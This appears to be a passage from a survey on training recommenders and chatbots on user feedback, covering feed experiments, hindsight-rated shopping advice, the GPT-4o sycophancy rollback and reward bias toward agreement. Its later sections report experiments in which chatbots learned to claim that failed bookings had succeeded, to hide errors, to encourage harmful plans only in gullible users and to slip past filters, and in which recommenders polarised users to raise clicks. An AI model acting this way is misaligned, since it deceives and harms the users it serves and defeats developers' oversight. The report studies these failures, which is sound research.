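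Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. Those tests covered the whole feed, so they do not show that political tweets kept people there, but they are consistent with the idea that time spent and stated preferences can diverge.

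Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each participant had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets came from that side, so people's considered preferences can evidently be partisan too.

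A small change to the rule avoided much of this. When two tweets had the same score, the team put the one without hostility to the reader's opponents first, which greatly reduced that hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so few civil tweets from the other side may have been available. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

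### Field experiments since the audit

The audit measured reactions to single tweets. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested longer exposure. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on life satisfaction or affective polarisation (the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other).

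The worse feelings about opponents in the audit therefore did not accumulate into a detectable change over seven weeks. Life satisfaction is a blunt measure, though, and could easily miss an hour a week of regretted scrolling. The experiment also exposed a weakness in the audit's comparison. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following accounts it had led them to, so a chronological feed partly reflects earlier recommendations.

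In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. They reranked these posts in the feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days. Moving the posts down reduced the gap in warmth by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

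In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a larger experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 American election. The alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, or reliable news, and one also demoted insults and outrage. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 points. The extension that reranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

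Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Less divisive feeds therefore do not always reduce the time people spend on a platform, and X's own ranking was apparently not maximising that time. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The experiment supports the audit's concern about divisive content. It does not show that people would be happier with a feed based on their stated preferences, because none of the five rankings used them.

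*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults, comes closer to testing that. Feeds that participants curated themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random orderings did. Yet they contained about as much content from the other political side, and participants said they wanted diverse perspectives. This differs from the partisan tilt in the audit, possibly because the audit had so few tweets to choose from. Both studies used feeds assembled for research, so neither shows what people would keep reading after a month.

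### Asking users

The obvious remedy is to ask people whether their time was well spent, but the wording and format of the question can matter a good deal. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), one group preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29%. Another group specified their wishes through a structured manual method and showed no clear preference, choosing the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%. A developer who used only the manual method might have concluded that asking people does not help.

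Surveys also produce far less data than behaviour does, by several orders of magnitude according to Kleinberg and colleagues, who therefore suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide, rather than to replace it. On the two platforms with identical session lengths, the average user has gained 2 after a session of one video. After a session of ten, she has gained 14.5 on the platform that holds her interest and lost 1.5 on the moreish one. A modest number of survey answers, sorted by session length, would be enough to tell the platforms apart. More generally, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if $q > p$ and falls if $p > q$.

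A developer can make further use of the same survey answers by training a model to predict them. Suppose that people who finish cookery videos call them worthwhile 80% of the time, while people who finish gossip clips do so 40% of the time. The model would learn that finishing a gossip clip is weaker evidence that the viewer valued it, and the platform could rank every video by its predicted answer. Milli and colleagues describe earlier research that similarly counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with, and helps predict, stated preferences.

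Meta's P[Love] works in much the same way, using a small number of hearts to predict hearts for unseen replies, and a survey model would have similar problems. The people who answer surveys may differ from those who close the pop-up. Once the platform optimises for the predicted answer, the prediction becomes a proxy reward, with the usual risk of over-optimisation. If the survey answers favour attacks on the other party, a more accurate model will reproduce that preference more faithfully.

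### Seeing who comes back

Return visits are more common than survey answers and may reflect more thought than clicks do. In the two-selves model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time system 1 is likely to waste.

The effect depends on what else users could be doing. Suppose that $W$, the value of their time elsewhere, is spread evenly between 0 and 3 across the population. With $\bar{v}$ at 3, $q$ at 0.5 and $p$ at 0, everybody uses the app and watches two videos on average. If the platform raises $p$ to 0.5, welfare becomes $6 - 3W$, so the third of users whose time is worth more than 2 stop coming. The rest watch three videos on average, which makes the average session half as long again, but total viewing is unchanged because only two thirds of users remain. If the platform had instead raised $q$ to 0.67, total viewing would have risen by half and nobody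 would have left. A developer can therefore distinguish the two changes in an A/B test by counting everyone assigned to each version, including people who stop visiting.

This inference fails if opening the app is itself an impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues treat users as unchanging, but acknowledge that habits may play a major role in overconsumption. Someone may open an app 30 times a day out of habit, whenever she is bored. Videos embedded in messages and other sites also bring people back without any decision to visit. Meta chose hearts because they were associated with retention, so its choice also depends on the assumption that people who return have benefited.

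Break prompts offer a more direct test because they interrupt system 1 and let system 2 decide whether to leave. If many people leave at the prompt, they had probably stayed longer than they wanted. If they carry on, they were probably still enjoying themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a platform should worry if more users switch on break reminders as it optimises for engagement.

### Rating advice after the outcome

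A user's immediate judgement of a chatbot can also be wrong because it depends on her expectations, which the chatbot has influenced. A shopper who has just been told that a television has 8K resolution will rate the conversation highly, whether or not the claim is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore propose collecting the rating after the user has seen the outcome.

Real outcomes can take months to arrive, and letting people suffer bad advice for the sake of training data would be wrong. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

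1. The chatbot advises a user, who then chooses a product or buys nothing.
2. A world model, here another language model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed.
3. An evaluator sees the conversation and the outcome and says which of two such interactions was better.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences, either through a reward model or with DPO.

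The world model predicts the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by making the user too optimistic. The hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues instead learns from the user's next message, which reflects whatever the user believes at that moment.

Liang and colleagues also derive how far the evaluator needs to see. If each future step counts γ times as much as the one before it, and the evaluator sees $N$ steps ahead, the comparison between two interactions can be off by at most

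$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a single step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when the evaluator sees no further steps and about 0.05 when she sees 50. The result assumes that the outcomes she sees are accurate.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see all the details. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, played the shopper, the evaluator and the world model, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training. Utility was −1 if the shopper bought a product without the required feature and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought a product with the feature, utility was the lowest price among such products divided by the price she paid.

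Liang and colleagues rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, using a reward model, average satisfaction reached 0.97 but utility fell to −0.71. At least 71% of shoppers must have bought an unsuitable product, because nothing else gives a negative score. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave satisfaction of 0.41 and utility of 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the hindsight came from a much smaller world model, the chatbot's own base model.

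The team then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
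|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a company that asked customers to rate the chat as it ended would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This study is stronger evidence than the simulation because people made the decisions and gave the ratings. But they were shopping for what the researchers told them to look for, with no money at stake, and they could only choose from fixed questions whose answers had been generated in advance.

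Shopping outcomes are also easy to simulate, since a television either has 8K resolution or does not. The outcome of advice about a career or a marriage is far harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues accept that complex situations will need other forms of hindsight. Errors in the world model can matter even though the chatbot's claims don't affect it. If it wrongly predicts that a certain brand is reliable, training will reward the chatbot for steering people towards that brand. People who bought nothing in the human study received no further information, so they would not have known to blame a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase. Similarly, when Cursor's autocomplete shows no suggestion, there is no feedback on whether the user would have wanted one.

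### Whose judgement should count

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show from data, that system 2's wishes are the person's actual preferences. Critics of paternalism would reject that assumption. A nurse might watch celebrity gossip after a night shift and say in a survey that she would rather be learning Spanish. A platform that replaced the gossip with Spanish lessons would be acting on an aspiration, and she might lose an hour of rest that she needed. She chose to watch knowing full well how tired she was, whereas she gave up nothing by answering the survey. The developer also chooses the survey's questions, when it appears and how much weight it gets, so a developer that claims to serve users' deeper wishes may be serving its own.

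In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, researchers and expert judges chose the goals, and the rankings slightly reduced hostility between the parties. The two rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes also made people's reported experience worse, by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations. Many people would accept a worse experience in exchange for a less hostile society, but that is a political judgement about what is good for everyone. It does not follow from what the users wanted, either immediately or on reflection. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise serious ethical and political questions.

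The paternalism objection is weaker as a defence of engagement ranking, because a feed has to put something first and a platform that ranks by clicks already favours users' impulses over their considered judgement. Paternalism is also less of a worry when the user makes the final decision, for example by switching on break reminders, choosing a chronological feed or returning a television. It is more of a worry when a developer infers a wish the user never expressed and changes the feed without telling her. Hindsight simulation falls between these cases, because a simulated evaluator rates the advice, but does so against a requirement the shopper stated before the conversation began.

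## When feedback rewards agreement and deception

A user may rate the worse of two replies more highly if the better one tells her something she does not want to hear. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, although the company's tests had mostly looked good. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

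### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines the promising ones into a single update. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, changed how the model used people's feedback and its memory of them, and added more recent data. OpenAI explained a week later that the update also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

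Changes that look harmless when tested separately can cause problems together. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.6 above a flattering one. If adding the thumbs reward favours flattery by 0.4 and another change favours it by 0.3, the frank reply still scores higher with either change alone. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, and training makes flattery more common.

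Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of prompts, checks its safety, asks experienced staff to talk to it, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. This model's results on the fixed tests generally looked good, but none of the fixed tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

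Four OpenAI employees told the New York Times that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version the company chose (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Return visits, like ratings, therefore favoured the sycophantic model. Three employees also said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

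The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users complained at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The published evidence does not prove that the thumbs reward caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the rollback removed all the changes at once, so it could not isolate the reward's effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined the update's components and concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But neither OpenAI post includes data from such an analysis. A controlled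 test would compare versions that differ only in the weight on thumbs ratings, as Meta did with hearts.

The new reward was probably not the only cause, because the restored version was sycophantic too. OpenAI had released that version in late March, before adding the reward, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had both gone too far. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish how much the chatbot contributed or whether training on ratings played a part, but they are a reason to treat validation as a potentially more serious problem than irritating praise.

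OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the approval process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These checks make the company more likely to notice a sycophantic model before release, but they do not change what users reward. To address that, OpenAI promised in its first post to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure satisfaction.

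### Why ratings favour agreement

Paid annotators have a similar bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that they were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how such a bias affects the trained model.

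Suppose that a user believes something false, and that the reference model agrees with her with probability $p$. As with edit costs, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β reweights each reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. The probability of agreement becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1 - p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over replies that agree with her, and $m_0$ is the average over replies that correct her. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

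If the model agrees 30% of the time before training and every agreeing reply scores one point above every correction, training with β at 1 raises agreement to 54%. Halving β, which weakens the penalty, raises it to 76%. The effect is much smaller for a model that is already accurate on the subject. If it started out agreeing only 1% of the time, the same reward with β at 1 would raise this to 2.7%.

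The average reward does not always predict whether training will make agreement more or less common. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 5. The agreeing replies average only 0.5, so the reward appears to favour honesty. With β at 5, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β at 1, it rises to 71%, because training concentrates on the few replies with very high scores. A developer who tested for sycophancy after light training could get a reassuring result that would not hold after heavier training.

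When the Bradley-Terry model describes annotators' choices correctly, the average reward gap between agreement and correction depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement. A few strong objections can therefore outweigh many mild preferences. If annotators chose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because agreement there was dangerous, the average log-odds would be −0.28. Correction would then receive the higher reward on average, even though annotators chose agreement more often in nine of the ten pairs.

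Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The team then had a chat model answer normally several times and kept the reply with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

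*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that sycophancy is a structural result of training on choices between replies. On this view, a choice cannot express everything a judge values, but agreement correlates with perceived quality and is easy for a model to learn, so more data of the same kind will not remove the problem. This may explain why the bias persists on some prompts, but it does not explain why the reward models, though trained on preferences, favoured correction on most of them.

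User feedback may be more biased than annotators' judgements. Users rate answers to their own questions, so a user who is mistaken may see a correct answer as an error. An annotator usually judges replies to someone else's question and may not share that person's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they have not tested this.

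They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the following amount from the reward of every agreeing reply:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example where agreement always scored one point more, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage exactly. In the example with a few charming replies, λ is about 1.8 when β is 1. The formula assumes that the developer can recognise agreement and knows when the user is wrong. Without knowing when the user is wrong, the developer would also penalise the chatbot for agreeing with people who are right. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with this correction, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit errors in the software that detects agreement.

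### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether thumbs ratings could also teach a chatbot to deceive and manipulate people. Besides the therapy-style conversations in which users wanted support for a harmful plan, they created three other settings:

- **Booking.** A user asks for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always returns an error that the user cannot see, and users tend to give bad feedback if the chatbot mentions it.
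- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling online or neglecting medication. If the user goes ahead, the simulation makes the experience a good one, which can raise later ratings.
- **Politics.** A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

Williams and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 openings for these conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the chatbot, and another copy of it played most of the users and rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini played the users because Llama was not realistic enough. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth by rating as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They updated the chatbot with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, and repeated the process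 with the updated version until the ratings levelled off.

In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to hide the error by claiming that the booking had succeeded, suggesting that the user might not want to go after all, or asking for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and many more users went ahead with them. In the political setting, it already often agreed with users before training, but training led it to endorse even extreme views. Google's Gemma 2 models, in three sizes, also learned harmful behaviour. A chatbot trained only on the advice setting consistently lied about bookings as well, so at least some of the deception carried over to a new task.

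In these runs, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, meaning feedback that a chatbot can make positive by harmful means such as deception. That is plausible for bookings, since users can't see the error, but most people seeking help with an addiction would probably not reward encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The chatbot saw notes describing each user as either gullible and dependent on its advice or independent, and only the gullible users gave gameable feedback. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

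A chatbot can earn the highest average rating by treating gameable users differently from everyone else. Suppose that gameable users rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and that everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A chatbot that encourages only the gameable users and gives everyone else good advice averages 1, so it would look slightly better in an A/B test than the one that gives everyone good advice.

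The way the researchers chose training examples may have strengthened the minority's influence. The top sixteenth is 6.25% of conversations, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of the thumbs-up examples. Real ratings may be similarly skewed, since people with strong reactions are probably more likely to press a thumbs button.

Removing explicit labels such as "gullible" from the notes on users is not enough to prevent targeting. In further tests, half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot still learned whom to encourage, faster than before. When there were no notes and the users' opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to tell users apart by their later messages. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

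Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, although it had not written such reasoning during training. This is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because the prompt pushed it to keep explaining its motives and a model's written reasoning may not match how it produces an answer.

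### Safety data and filtering

To keep the chatbot safe while it learned from users, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. The harmful behaviour did not fall by much, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. One possible reason is that the model learns how to respond to most people from general safety examples, but still learns from the ratings when to make an exception.

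The team also tried using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training, whatever rating the user had given. They tested four versions:

- a short instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a longer set of written principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal of any conversation above 2;
- the short instruction, with rejected conversations used as thumbs-down examples instead of being discarded.

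Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version of it was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking without mentioning the error. This was harder for the judge to detect, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions named hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It may also be harder for users to discover, because a traveller who decides not to travel may never learn that the tool failed, whereas one who believes a false confirmation will eventually find that she has no ticket.

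In the therapy and political settings, the judge filtered out most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. If users reward small steps towards encouragement, each round can make slightly stronger encouragement more likely. A stricter filter would remove more of the borderline conversations, but it would also remove harmless ones.

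A language-model judge may be especially bad at recognising improvements that depend on what users know. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revised answers written with and without users' feedback. When a model fixed a problem only because a user had pointed it out, the judges often preferred the worse answer. The judges were assessing quality rather than harm, so the result does not apply directly to safety filters. But it suggests that a developer who removes whatever a judge dislikes could lose some of the most informative feedback.

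Standard tests often failed to detect the harm after training. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user says they like it or wrote it. Williams and colleagues also measured how often the model completed sentences with toxic language. The scores often barely changed even when all the training users were gameable. When 2% were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. In the therapy setting, adding safety data improved the scores without reducing the harmful behaviour.

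These tests include no troubled users with notes saying they trust the chatbot completely, so they don't elicit harmful behaviour from a model that is harmful only to such users. Language-model judges recognised openly harmful replies in the therapy and political settings when given conversations like those used in training. But normally only the developer has such conversations, so outside researchers could easily miss the problem.

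### How far simulated users can be trusted

The main objection is that no real person rated any of these conversations. The researchers decided which users would reward harm, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for risky choices to turn out well. A chatbot trained to maximise such ratings was likely to behave badly if the training method worked. Commercial developers also combine user ratings with other rewards, whereas this training used only the simulated users' ratings.

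Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic and do not claim to estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real products. They argue that a small minority of users is enough to cause it. Some people probably do reward a chatbot for supporting a bad decision, and the 2% experiment suggests that a model could learn to identify them during training. Collecting real ratings would mean repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use, which would be expensive and ethically questionable.

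A 2024 study with human participants by Wen and colleagues found that training on annotators' judgements can produce models that mislead people about whether their answers are correct. Annotators should be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it. The study supports the general mechanism in a setting with lower stakes, but it does not show selective harm to vulnerable users.

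The reply is convincing about what can happen, but less so about how many gameable ratings a commercial system would need before it learned to target anyone, since other rewards could outweigh them. The experiment also gave the minority a clear and consistent pattern of feedback, while real users may encourage a chatbot one day and complain about the same behaviour the next. There seems to be no published replication on a current frontier model, so it is unclear whether stronger models would be more resistant or better at identifying users whose feedback can be gamed.

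The GPT-4o case is the closest real example. The model was far larger than Llama-3-8B, and its rewards included thumbs ratings from real users. The case supports the prediction that developers who rely on user satisfaction can mistake sycophancy for an improvement. But the model flattered users so widely that they noticed within days. A version that flattered only a small minority would probably have drawn fewer complaints.

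### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy by scoring replies in conversations that resembled real use and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

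These are large improvements, and the second result comes from real conversations. But a model trained on a sycophancy score can improve its score by flattering people in ways the scoring software misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, raises this worry, though it accepts that subtler flattery is better in the short term than the earlier kind. The booking experiment partly supports this concern, because filtering out lies there led to steering. Independent human ratings of the same conversations would help show whether GPT-5 flatters people less or only less obviously.

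OpenAI also trained GPT-5's reasoning model on impossible tasks, including some with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On impossible coding tasks, the rate was 17%, compared with 47% for o3. In both the browsing test and the booking experiment, the user cannot see that a tool has failed. The results suggest that rewarding honesty directly can work much better than adding general safety examples, though the two studies used different models and OpenAI's test did not involve users who rewarded lies.

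Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the manipulation experiments, have since worked with OpenAI on testing models before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that takes conversations from an earlier model, removes identifying information, and generates a new reply at a chosen point. These conversations include the kinds of users and requests that the model will meet, which addresses a weakness of the standard sycophancy tests. However, the method does not show how the user would have reacted to the new reply, so it is better suited to finding bad advice than to measuring its effect on people.

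In another project, OpenAI uses language models to look for past conversations in which a user became more upset or discouraged, and to assess whether ChatGPT's replies were at fault. This can find problems that users never report. It would be less useful for detecting sycophancy, since a flattered user may be happy. In October 2025, OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model to improve its replies to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted.

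User behaviour still influences ChatGPT's training in other ways. GPT-5 launched with a router, which decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which replies they prefer and whether answers are correct. The software company Arize reports that OpenAI also uses a language model to extract feedback from the conversations of users who have agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. This reportedly yields two to three times as much usable feedback. OpenAI does not appear to have said how much weight thumbs ratings now have in training.

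Commercial pressure to please users has continued. Some people found GPT-5 cold after the older model, so OpenAI let them choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

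## When the system changes what users want

In the two-selves model, each user has two fixed sets of wishes. Real tastes change, and a recommender can be one of the causes. Whether training rewards the recommender for changing them depends largely on how far into the future it counts clicks.

Suppose the reader of a news app clicks 40% of a varied mix of stories. She clicks only 20% of stories about celebrity trials at first, but after ten of them she is hooked and clicks 60%. Over ten recommendations, the varied mix gets 4 clicks and the trials get 2. Over 20, both get 8. Over 30, the trials lead by 14 to 12, and the lead keeps growing. Showing her the trials therefore helps a system that maximises clicks over a month, but not one that maximises only the next click. The system can discover this from records in which a run of ignored stories tends to come before a run of clicked ones, without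 any concept of taste.

### Polarising users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering and define it by the causal routes from a recommendation to reward. On the intended route, a recommendation leads to a click, which earns reward. On a second route, the recommendation changes the user's opinions, which then affect later clicks. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by the second route. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Nobody can train a real recommender under that condition, so the definition of "exploits" is mainly useful in simulations.

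User tampering differs from reward tampering, in which a system alters the rule that computes its score. In user tampering, the reward for a click stays the same and only the user's behaviour changes. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity at risk of tampering has no effect on what the system observes next. That assumption fails here because a user's opinions affect her clicks, which the system has to observe to learn. Another remedy is to model her preferences at the start and score every recommendation against that model. But if she later became interested in politics of her own accord, the app would still treat her as uninterested in it.

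To test whether a system would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated an app that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side raises users' chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75%. This rule simplifies a finding from social media studies that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

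They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. For example, if eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the 75% limit, the recommender would get about 15 clicks from the strong-left user by showing seven left-wing articles, then those eight, then 15 more left-wing ones. It would get 12 by showing left-wing articles throughout.

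A much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly arrived at the polarising strategy even though an alternative was nearly as good. But the simple rule's random phase also included some opposing articles, so it benefited from a little accidental polarisation. The experiment shows that tampering can be the best strategy when users react this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best strategy, so the result doesn't show how readily a large commercial system would find that strategy.

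### Short horizons and feedback loops

One response is to stop the system from planning ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models and using long-term learning only for those that represent other interests, such as those of the people who make the content. The model that represents the user would account only for the present.

A system with a short horizon has no incentive to change a user's tastes, but it can still change them. Suppose a viewer would click 50% of cookery videos and 45% of fishing videos. An app that maximises the next click shows her cookery every time. If each video slightly increases her interest in its subject, she may soon click 60% of cookery videos, and fishing falls further behind. This feedback loop narrows her tastes, although the app would have made the same choices if tastes never changed.

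A system that is supposed to have a short horizon can also end up with a longer one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change their own future inputs. A news app can do this by changing what its readers like or by driving some readers away. In their terms, the incentive to cause such changes is hidden if the system behaves as though it did not exist, however long the system trains. A change in the training method can reveal the incentive, so that the system starts to act on it.

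Population-based training can favour systems that change their users. Many copies of a system learn in parallel, and at regular intervals the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Even if each copy learns only from immediate rewards, one that has made its users more predictable will score well by the time of selection, so its behaviour spreads.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game. In each round, an agent can "defect", which adds half a point now but takes a full point from the next round, or "cooperate", which does neither. An agent that considers only the present should defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now to change the situation later, as a news app does when it cultivates a taste for celebrity trials.

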